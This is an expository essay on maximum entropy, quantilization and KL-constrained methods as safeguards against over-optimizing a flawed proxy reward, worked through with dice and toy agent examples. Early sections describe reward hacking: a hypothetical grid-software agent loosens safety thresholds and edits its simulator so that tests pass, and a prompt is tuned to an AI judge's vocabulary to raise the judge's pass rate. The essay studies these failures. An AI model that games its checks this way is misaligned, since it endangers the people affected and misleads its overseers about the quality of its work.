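# Maximum entropy methods as protection against over-committing to an objective

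## What does it mean to commit too hard to an objective?

Maximum entropy methods are rules for choosing a probability distribution when the known facts leave many possible. The classic rule is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the facts. Related rules are to choose the one closest to some starting distribution. Both matter to AI safety because designers nearly always specify an agent's objective imperfectly. The hope is that an agent whose behaviour stays spread out, or close to behaviour people already know, will rely less on whatever the designers got wrong.

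In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its designers must write a reward function before training starts. The agent cannot read the *true objective*, which is what the designers want, exactly, so it optimizes a score called the *proxy reward* instead. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the reward function as a proxy that correlates with the true objective over some range of policies, and the correlation can break.

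*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent earns an excellent score while putting the grid at serious risk of a blackout. An agent taking random actions would have done little harm, since even getting a code change accepted takes some skill.

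*Over-optimization* means raising the proxy reward so far that the true objective falls. In a milder failure, the score rises but the quality of the work stays the same. Wahi (2026) reports an example from a production system in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

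### Why harder maximization favours the errors

A proxy that overstates the value of every action by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly, as Wahi points out, so an agent that maximizes it picks the right one. The agent can pick the wrong action when the error varies from action to action. A high score can then come from high value or from a large overestimate, and picking the highest score selects for both.

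Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even in careful decision analysis. Someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to get less than estimated. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the five bad actions averages about $96, so the agent picks a bad action roughly nine times in ten. Searching over more actions makes this worse because the highest estimate then tends to contain a larger error.

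A result can be disappointing without being harmful, though. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into kinds. In the regressional kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects on the noise. This happens with any inexact measure, but it can be benign. If the proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value. The extremal kind is more dangerous because the highest scores lie in a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models,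 where strong optimization pushes them toward outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

Which kind dominates seems to depend on whether very large errors are more common than very large successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent theorems showing that when such errors are more common, further optimization can lower the true objective, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues think this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true objective and so check the extremes in advance. The theorems cover only specific families of distributions, so calling this a plausible default is a judgement.

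In the best-known pattern, true performance rises and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found this with high probability across a wide range of environments. Wahi cites an analysis with other patterns, where true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

Judging whether an agent has committed too hard also requires a baseline. An agent can fall well short of the best possible policy, which theorists often use as the baseline, and still do some good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses the value that people would have had if they had deployed no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, so the paper adds a second, typically far lower threshold for catastrophe. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares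 the agent with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy earned.

### A running example

Suppose an agent must choose one of four actions. The *reference distribution*, written π0, is the starting distribution over these actions, and we measure departures from it. It might describe how often a competent person would take each one.

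| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Action D exploits a flaw in the proxy, like the loosened thresholds on the grid. It earns a proxy reward of 10 but causes a hidden harm of 20 that the proxy leaves out. An agent that follows the reference has an expected proxy reward of 0.30×1 + 0.19×2 + 0.01×10 = 0.78 and an expected hidden harm of 0.01×20 = 0.2, for a net value of 0.58. An agent that maximizes the proxy always picks D, for a net value of 10 − 20 = −10. The best action is C, but an agent can't tell from the proxy rewards alone that it should avoid D.

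*When to use quantilization*, another LessWrong essay, sets up the general problem in much the same way, with an explicit reward that the agent can see and an implicit one that it cannot. Its key assumption is that the average hidden loss under the reference is at most some fixed amount, here 0.2. The essay justifies this on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out the ones they often commit themselves.

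Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a reasonable proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. The score in this example fails that test. Without D, it agrees perfectly with the true reward, but with D included at one draw in a hundred, the correlation is about −0.25. A designer might easily miss this, because fifty draws from the reference have about a 60% chance of not containing D.

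### Measuring spread and departure

Four quantities recur below. All logarithms are natural, so the units of the first two are nats.

*Entropy*, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a distribution is. The reference has an entropy of 0.50×0.693 + 0.30×1.204 + 0.19×1.661 + 0.01×4.605 = 1.07. Four equally likely actions give the maximum, log 4 = 1.39, and a policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero.

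*KL divergence*, Σ π log(π/π0), is the log-ratio of a policy's probabilities to the reference's, averaged over the policy's own actions. For the agent that always picks D, it is log(1/0.01) = 4.61. If the reference were uniform over the four actions, KL divergence would equal log 4 minus the policy's entropy, so lowering it would be the same as raising the policy's entropy.

The *maximum ratio* is the largest value of π(a)/π0(a) over all actions. Always picking D gives 1/0.01 = 100.

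*Chi-squared divergence* is the average under π0 of (π/π0 − 1)². It penalizes large ratios more than KL divergence does. For the same agent, it is 0.99×(0 − 1)² + 0.01×(100 − 1)² = 99.

The table below adds two more policies. One always takes C. The other follows the reference except that it moves nine percentage points of probability from A to D.

| Policy | Entropy | KL divergence | Maximum ratio | Chi-squared | Proxy reward | True value |
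|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.07 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Nine points moved to D | 1.27 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.83 | 1.68 | −0.32 |
| Always C | 0 | 1.66 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Always D | 0 | 4.61 | 100 | 99 | 10 | −10 |

None of these numbers measures harm. The second policy has higher entropy than the reference and a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from it, yet its true value is negative. Always taking C has a much larger KL divergence but gives the best result available. Of the three measures of departure, only the maximum ratio places the second policy further from the reference than always taking C. Wahi notes that a policy can move far in directions where the proxy stays accurate, and that a small shift can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting point.

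### Three responses to doubt

An agent or its designers may well suspect that the proxy is wrong somewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt and never thought of lava. Any reward for crossing lava, high or low, would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot should treat the reward it received as evidence about what the designer meant, and hold a probability distribution over the rewards that fit that evidence.

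An agent with a distribution over possible objectives still has to decide how to act on it. If it maximizes expected reward over those objectives, it is maximizing their mean, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, so its uncertainty affects the decision only through that mean. Suppose that in the running example the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to D having a hidden penalty of 20. The mean reward of D is then 10 − 0.3×20 = 4, which still beats C, so the agent takes D every time. It would switch to C only if it put the probability above 0.4.

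The agent could instead guard against the worst objective on its list. It would then count D as −10 and take C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans this way and avoids the lava, but they concede that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

There is a continuum between the mean and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who can shift the agent's beliefs toward lower rewards, but incurs a penalty of β for every nat of KL divergence from the original beliefs. The score of D becomes −β log(0.7·e^(−10/β) + 0.3·e^(10/β)). This score approaches the mean, 4, as β grows, and the worst case, −10, as β approaches zero. At β = 10 it is about −0.7, so the agent prefers C. The common shortcut of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean gives about −0.2 at the same β. Here β sets the penalty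 for changing a belief about reward, which need not equal the penalty for changing the agent's policy.

The remaining response leaves the proxy alone and limits how far the policy may depart from known behaviour. If no action may have more than five times its reference probability, the agent takes D at most 5% of the time, whether or not anyone suspected D. The designers don't have to list the ways the proxy could be wrong, but they do need a reference distribution that gives the harmful action a low probability.

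Guarding against the worst can lead back to the same place. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the true reward be anything that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy under the reference, and look for the policy with the best worst case. If one rescales the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then for a single decision that policy maximizes

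ρ·E[proxy] − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. Worst-case caution about the reward has turned into a penalty on departure, and the penalty grows as the correlation weakens. Where the reference never takes an action, the correlation says nothing about it, and the worst case there has no floor.

*Goodhart's Curse* gives a reason not to rely on the agent's doubt alone. Suppose the designers define human values by reference to human brains, but get the definition slightly wrong. A weak agent is unsure what the definition implies, so it stays cautious. A stronger one studies brains until it is certain that the definition favours giving everyone heroin, and doubt no longer restrains it. The essay also urges caution about limits on optimization, because an agent could exploit a loophole in the definition of the limit in the same way.

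### The four methods

*Maximum entropy inference* concerns belief: among all the distributions that fit the known facts, it selects the one with the highest entropy.

*Entropy-regularized policies* apply a similar preference to action, by having the agent maximize expected reward plus β times the entropy of its own policy.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. MIRI's post announcing the idea, *New paper*, calls this a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the reference distribution reflects what a human would be likely to do.

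*KL-constrained fine-tuning* is common when training language models on human feedback. It trains the model to maximize E[r] − β·KL, where r is the proxy reward and KL is the KL divergence of the new policy from the model before this training.

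## Why is the most spread-out distribution a cautious choice of belief?

Suppose all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Infinitely many distributions over the six faces fit that average. The die might land on four half the time and five the other half, or on one 30% of the time and six the other 70%. A forecaster who has to name a single distribution needs a rule for choosing it.

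In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the candidate with the most entropy. He wanted the rule for physics, and later used this die to illustrate it. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from SFI Press, explains that he thought the entropy of thermodynamics and Claude Shannon's entropy of information came from the same logic, so that statistical mechanics becomes a form of statistical inference.

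Jaynes argued that any less spread-out distribution adds information the forecaster does not have. The mathematician Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, quotes a later preface in which Jaynes wrote that maximum entropy "protects us against drawing conclusions not warranted by the data." Assessing that claim requires knowing what harm an unwarranted conclusion would do.

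### Deriving the distribution

The task is to maximize −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the probabilities of the six faces, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i·pᵢ = 4.5. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here μ and λ, and looks for a stationary point of

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i·pᵢ − 4.5).

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λi = 0, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(λi). Because the probabilities sum to one,

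pᵢ = exp(λi)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(λj) over the six faces.

All of these are positive, and since entropy is strictly concave, there is only one maximum. We still need to find the λ that gives the right mean. At λ = 0 the die is fair. At λ ≈ 0.371 the mean is 4.5, and each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. The probabilities, from one to six, are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 1.614 nats, compared with log 6 = 1.792 for a fair die.

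The same distribution also maximizes the expected face plus β times the entropy, with β = 1/λ ≈ 2.7 and no constraint on the mean. Fixing the mean and adding a weighted entropy term to the objective give the same family of distributions.

A forecaster with a starting distribution can choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it that fits the new facts. The solution multiplies each starting probability, rather than an equal weight, by an exponential factor. In the running example, suppose an observer expects an agent to follow the reference, and then learns only that its average proxy reward is 1.68. The closest distribution with that average gives actions A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.38, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.09, which raises the observer's estimate for the harmful action D from 1% to about 9%.

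### An argument from consistency

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a justification that does not involve loss. They listed conditions that any rule for revising a distribution should meet when the new information consists of averages. The rule should give one answer to each problem, and that answer should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Information about two separate systems should lead to the same beliefs whether the forecaster treats the systems separately or together. A similar condition applies to separate subsets of the outcomes. Shore and Johnson argued that any rule meeting all these conditions must give the same results as minimizing KL divergence from the starting distribution.

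The argument for entropy depends heavily on the condition about separate systems. Suppose two dice each have a mean of 4.5 and we have no information linking them. Maximizing entropy over the 36 joint outcomes makes the dice independent, so a pair of ones has probability 0.054² ≈ 0.003. A forecaster could instead measure spread by 1 − Σp², which looks just as reasonable. Maximizing that over the same outcomes gives a pair of ones probability zero, even though either die may still show a one.

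But Jos Uffink argued in 1995 that it is consistent to leave two dice correlated when nobody has said that they are independent, and that the reasonable part of the conditions also allows a wider family of entropies. Krobel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise find a one-parameter class of entropies that the Shore–Johnson axioms admit. The consistency argument therefore depends on a strong reading of independence. Even on that reading, it does not quantify how badly a forecaster could do.

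### A game against nature

That figure comes from treating the forecast as a move in a game. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, showed that a game underlies both the maximum entropy rule and the version with a starting distribution. Topsøe later said that E. Pfaffelhuber had the idea independently and that subsequent authors often overlooked them both. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the result well beyond the original case.

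In the game, the forecaster announces probabilities q for the six faces. An opponent, called Nature, chooses the die's actual distribution P from those that fit the report. If the die shows face x, the forecaster loses −log q(x). This *log loss* is small when the forecast gave the outcome a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. The loss is 0.69 if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

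Log loss has a concrete meaning in at least two settings, data compression and repeated betting. A code built on the forecast q uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x, so the expected loss in bits is the average message length. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) call this the code length game and consider its equilibrium more basic than the maximum entropy principle. In betting, if every face of the die pays six times the stake, a gambler who spreads all their money according to q multiplies it by 6q(x) on each roll, so their expected log wealth grows by 1.792 minus the expected log loss.

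Now take the maximum entropy forecast for the die, p*. Its logarithm is linear in the face, so the loss on face i is

−log p*(i) = 3.283 − 0.371·i.

The expected loss therefore depends on P only through its mean. For every distribution with a mean of 4.5, it is 3.283 − 0.371×4.5 = 1.614, so this is also the forecast's worst-case expected loss over those distributions. For example, a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, gives (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614. A die that shows only ones and sixes, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, gives 0.3×2.912 + 0.7×1.057 = 1.614.

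Every forecast other than p* has a higher worst-case loss. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and any other forecast loses more by exactly the KL divergence of the truth from the forecast. So if Nature picks p*, any other forecast loses more than 1.614, and its worst case is at least that bad. The distribution p* also has the most entropy of those Nature can pick. The entropy of any such distribution P is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows P, which can't exceed the 1.614 that p* would lose against P.

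Grünwald and Dawid point out that the forecaster may announce a distribution with any mean, not just 4.5. The cautious forecast has a mean of 4.5 anyway. Another forecast with that mean gives a six probability 0.5 and each other face 0.1. It does better than p* against the die with only ones and sixes, losing 1.18, but it loses 2.30 against the die with only fours and fives. The fair-die forecast loses 1.79 every time, but a constant loss makes a forecast cautious only if it is also as low as possible.

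The equality between greatest entropy and smallest worst-case loss requires the set of candidate distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads either 10% or 80% of the time. The 80% coin has more entropy, but a forecast of 80% loses about 1.47 on average if the coin is actually the 10% one. A forecast of 50% loses 0.69 with either coin, but it is the maximum entropy choice only after the forecaster adds every mixture of the two coins to the set. Known averages, like the die's, always give a convex set.

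Nature is rarely a real opponent. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016) use a similar game in *Robust probability updating* and call it fictional. In their view, a forecaster who doesn't know how Nature chooses, and doesn't want to make assumptions about it, still gains a fixed limit on expected loss. A forecaster with good reason to believe that dice of this sort usually favour sixes would do better on average by using that belief. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to guard against the worst case in this way, and warn that worst-case rules have problems of their own.

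### Each loss has its own entropy

The argument above used log loss from the start. Grünwald and Dawid ask what happens when the forecaster cares about something else. For any loss function L(x, a), where x is the outcome and a is the forecaster's act, they define the entropy of P as the lowest expected loss that someone who knew P could achieve:

H(P) = min over a of E_P[L(x, a)].

The entropy H of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that any act can achieve against it. Under log loss, H is Shannon's entropy. Under broad conditions, the cautious act is a best response to the candidate distribution with the highest H. "Spread out" therefore means "hard to act well against", and which distributions are hard depends on the kind of decision being made.

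One alternative is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, with the face rolled counting as 1 and the others as 0. The corresponding entropy is 1 − Σp². For the die with mean 4.5, maximizing this entropy gives probabilities that rise in a straight line instead of exponentially. The table gives each forecast's worst expected loss over all dice with a mean of 4.5.

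| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Worst log loss | Worst Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Shannon entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Most Brier entropy | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Half on six | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.79 | 0.83 |

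The Shannon forecast is the safest under log loss, but it is barely safer than the fair-die forecast under the Brier score. The Brier forecast is the safest under the Brier score, but it is less safe than the fair-die forecast under log loss.

The differences can be much larger. If the forecaster has to name a number and is scored by squared error, the entropy is the variance. The cautious number to name is 4.5, but the die with the highest entropy shows a one 30% of the time and a six 70% of the time, which few people would call the least committal description.

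Under zero-one loss, the forecaster guesses a face and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. The entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely face, and the distribution that maximizes it puts 1/4 on each face from three to six and nothing on one or two. Any way of guessing among those four faces does equally well against that distribution, but some ways are safer than others. Someone who always guesses six is never right if the die shows only fours and fives, while guessing three, four, five and six with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 guarantees being right at least a quarter of the time. The forecaster can't work out these probabilities from the maximum entropy distribution alone. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of a coin about which the forecaster knows nothing. Every way of guessing is a best response to the 50–50 distribution, but only guessing at random with equal chances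 is safe, so they write that finding the maximum entropy distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in this case.

So in general, the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy is the cautious choice only when log loss measures what is at stake. In special cases, other losses lead to the same choice. For example, when nothing distinguishes the outcomes, every reasonable measure of spread leads to equal probabilities. Van Ommen and colleagues found a wider class of problems, described below, in which the same answer is safest for many loss functions.

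### The conflict with conditioning

Most statisticians revise beliefs by conditioning, which means keeping the possibilities that fit the evidence and rescaling their probabilities. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning, and the die shows how. Before any report, the maximum entropy distribution is that of a fair die, so a three or a four has probability 1/3. After a report that the mean is 4.5, the probability is 0.114 + 0.165 ≈ 0.28. A reported mean of 2.5 gives the mirror-image distribution, and so the same probability. Every mean other than 3.5 brings it below 1/3, because the probabilities of the faces are proportional to powers of x = exp(λ), and for any x other than 1, x³ + x⁴ is less than both x² + x⁵ and x + x⁶.

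The forecaster therefore knows in advance that news about the mean will never raise the probability of a three or a four and will almost always lower it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the current probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold after the news. Maximum entropy and probability theory can agree only if the forecaster was already certain that the reported mean would be 3.5. Teddy Seidenfeld argued again in 1986 that the two are incompatible, and Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that the same problem affects their generalized entropies.

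Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example of the problem in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin has parachuted into territory that is half Red and half Blue, and each half contains a headquarters area and a second area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Headquarters radios that it doesn't know which half she is in, but that if she is in Red, the odds are three to one that she is in its headquarters area. Of the distributions that fit this message, the one with the smallest KL divergence from her starting beliefs raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to about 0.533. Most people feel that the message contained no information about whether she is in Red or Blue. Any odds other than one to one would also have raised the probability of Blue, including odds of one to three.

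Defenders of the rule reply that a forecaster can condition on an event but not on a mean. "The die shows an even number" is an event because it picks out a set of faces. "The mean is 4.5" describes the distribution itself, so on this view it has no prior probability, and there is nothing to average over. When the information does confine the outcome to a set, minimizing KL divergence gives the same answer as conditioning. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives both the minimum KL rule and Bayes's rule from one set of axioms, modified from Jaynes's. The reply works well for a stipulation, such as a physicist's choice of temperature for a gas. It works less well for Judy Benjamin, because headquarters could have sent her a different message, which makes "headquarters sent this message" an event.

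van Ommen and colleagues put the fault in a sample space that leaves out how the message came about. In their example, someone rolls a fair die and reveals only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Simple conditioning gives a three probability 1/4. But suppose the only other message the speaker could have sent was {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then a three would have gone from 1/6 to 1/4 whichever message came, which is the same trouble that Friedman and Shimony found. If the speaker picks at random when both messages are true, the right answer for a three is 1/6.

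The listener may not know how the speaker picks, so van Ommen and colleagues let the speaker play Nature's part. For log loss, the safest response to {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1/3 each for one and two and 1/6 each for three and four. Averaging over the two messages gives back the fair die, which removes the conflict with ordinary probability. The same method gives the familiar answer of 2/3 for the remaining door in the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a host who knows where the prize is opens one of the two doors that the contestant did not choose. For some arrangements of messages, including both of these, the safest answer is the same for many loss functions, though in very similar games log loss and the Brier score can give different answers. The repair is convincing for messages of this kind, but it requires the forecaster to know which other messages were possible, and a bare report of an average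 usually leaves that out.

Maximum entropy and conditioning can also agree about a record of past rolls. Suppose we treat every possible sequence of a hundred rolls as equally likely, then learn that the rolls averaged 4.5. Many tallies have that average, but some come from far more sequences than others. A tally of 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes, which is close to the maximum entropy probabilities, comes from about 87,000 times as many sequences as a tally of fifty sixes and ten of every other face. A roll picked at random from the record therefore has roughly the maximum entropy distribution.

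To learn about the next roll from earlier ones, however, a forecaster needs a prior over the ways a die can be loaded. *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a LessWrong essay, describes a robot from Jaynes's textbook that gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability, so its probability for the next result stays at 1/2 however many it sees. A similar robot watching the die would always give each face 1/6. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, solved Jaynes's die problem with a Bayesian prior and got answers that differ radically from the maximum entropy one and that Frieden calculates to be much more probable. That calculation depends on the prior, which the worst-case argument does not use. Someone who trusts the prior has little reason to prefer the maximum entropy answer.

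### When the constraint is wrong

The LessWrong essay also questions the constraint itself, because an observed average of 4.5 doesn't mean that one should expect 4.5 from the next roll. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, nine heads in ten tosses give a probability of 10/12 ≈ 0.83 for another head, instead of 0.9. The gap matters when there are few observations, since four rolls of a fair die average 4.5 or more about 16% of the time.

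If the true mean is m, the maximum entropy forecast for a reported mean of 4.5 has an expected loss of 3.283 − 0.371·m. If the die is actually fair, that loss is 1.985, compared with 1.792 for a forecaster who ignored the report and treated every face as equally likely. A false constraint can thus leave a cautious forecaster worse off than no constraint. A true mean above 4.5 makes the loss smaller, so the forecast is just as safe if the report says only that the mean is at least 4.5.

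A forecaster who distrusts the figure can replace it with a range and apply the same method. Suppose the true mean could be anywhere from 4 to 5. The maximum entropy distribution then has a mean of 4, the end nearest to a fair die, and its worst expected loss is 1.749. That is 0.135 more than before, because the distribution has to cover a wider range. The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside the range, so the method only protects against doubts that the forecaster included. The method also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities.

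### From a forecast to an action

If the constraint is true, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected log loss no greater than its own entropy. Most agents don't have logarithmic stakes, but the gambler with the die does, so this bound also guarantees a rate of growth in the gambler's wealth. Betting in proportion to p* makes log wealth grow by an average of at least 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 per roll, whichever die with a mean of 4.5 is in use.

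In the running example, suppose the agent thinks the hidden cost of action D is 0, 10 or 20, and it knows that the average cost of exploits like this one is 6. The maximum entropy belief gives the three costs probabilities of about 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15, and its expected log loss is 0.97 under any actual distribution of these costs with a mean of 6. But the agent maximizes expected value, so only the mean affects its choice, and it still takes D every time. It would do the same with any other belief whose mean is 6, including one that puts all the probability on 0 and 20.

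## Does doubt about the objective give a reason to act randomly?

The agent in the running example takes D every time, however widely it spreads its belief about the hidden cost. Jaynes, the best-known advocate of spread-out beliefs, might not have minded the lack of randomness. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) quotes his view that for any randomized method, there is a deterministic one that gets better results from the same data, though it takes more thought.

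### Averaging the objectives

An agent that is unsure which reward is right can work out a policy's value under each candidate and average the results. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the best policy for such an agent is simply the best policy for the mean reward. Once the policy is fixed, the environment determines how often the agent will visit each state s. If d(s) is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less, the policy's value under a reward R is

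V = Σ d(s)·R(s).

The visits d(s) depend on the policy, not on R, so the average of V over the candidate rewards is Σ d(s)·E[R(s)]. The agent can therefore replace its distribution over rewards with the mean reward without changing how it ranks policies.

An agent that maximizes expected score has no need to randomize. In a single decision, a policy's expected score is a weighted average of the actions' mean rewards. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. When the best actions are exactly tied, mixing them gives the same expected score as choosing one. More generally, Icard states that randomizing can strictly help only if some mixture is worth more than the average of the things mixed, which is never true of expected value.

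*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can step left, step right or stay put. One candidate reward counts the turns it spends in the left-hand square, and the other counts the turns it spends in the right-hand square. If the robot thinks the left-hand reward is even slightly more likely to be the correct one, and can't learn more about which is correct, it should go left and stay there. Armstrong argues that this only looks like a case of Goodhart's law. The behaviour is optimal given what the robot was told, and people find it alarming because they know something about the rewards that they didn't tell the robot.

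Diminishing returns could be one such fact. Suppose n turns in the correct square are worth √n, and the robot has ten turns and believes with probability 0.6 that the left square is correct. Ignoring travel time, its best plan is to spend seven turns on the left and three on the right, for an expected value of 2.28, compared with 1.90 for spending all ten on the left. The robot divides its time between the squares, but it follows a fixed schedule and doesn't need to act randomly.

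### Two objectives and a coin toss

Some proposals use the worst case instead of the average. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes one such training method, for settings where the true reward is uncertain. Using the worst case can produce randomness, though less often than one might expect.

Suppose an agent manages a company's old files. The owner wants either to free up space or to keep complete records, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Action X deletes the files, Y duplicates them, and Z compresses them.

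| Policy | Score if the owner wants space | Score if the owner wants records | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (delete) | 10 | −8 | 1 | −8 |
| Y (copy) | −8 | 10 | 1 | −8 |
| Toss a coin between X and Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z (compress) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, the averager is indifferent between them and gains nothing from the coin. For the worst-case reasoner, the coin raises the guaranteed expected score from −8 to 1. If Z is also available, both choose it without randomizing. Mixing in X or Y would lower the average score, so no mixture guarantees as much as Z's 2.

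A small change in scores can stop the worst-case reasoner from always choosing the safe option. If Z scored 3 for space and 1 for records, the best guarantee would come from taking Z nine times in ten and Y the tenth time, for an expected 1.9 under either objective. The averager would still take Z every time, but it is cautious only while its beliefs are nearly balanced. Once it puts more than 5/9 probability on the owner wanting space, it deletes the files, even though it may still see a 44% chance that this is a serious mistake.

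The guaranteed 1 is also only an expected score. The agent still ends up either deleting the files or copying them, and whichever objective is right, it has a 50% chance of scoring −8. Howard Raiffa described a similar hedge in 1961. Someone facing an urn of green and yellow balls in unknown proportions can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning. After the toss, though, they hold an ordinary bet on one colour. *Preference for randomization* treats the two stages separately, because a mixture can provide a hedge before the toss without providing one after it. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers various justifications for choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

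An agent with a thousand independent folders and one unknown objective could get a real hedge by deleting half the folders and copying the other half. It would then average exactly 1 per folder, again without randomizing.

### When the reward can respond to the policy

Whether tossing a coin helps depends on when the owner picks the objective and what the owner knows by then. Suppose the owner is hostile, hears the agent's policy, and then picks whichever objective makes that policy do worst. An agent that always deletes gets −8, and one that tosses a coin after the owner has picked gets an expected 1. If the owner can wait to see how the coin lands, the agent gets −8 either way. If the owner picked an objective beforehand, without regard to the policy, the agent can form a belief about it and the argument for averaging applies again. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*,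 model a person who thinks nature settles part of the uncertainty before she moves and part afterwards. In their model, randomizing may remove some but not all of the effect of the ambiguity.

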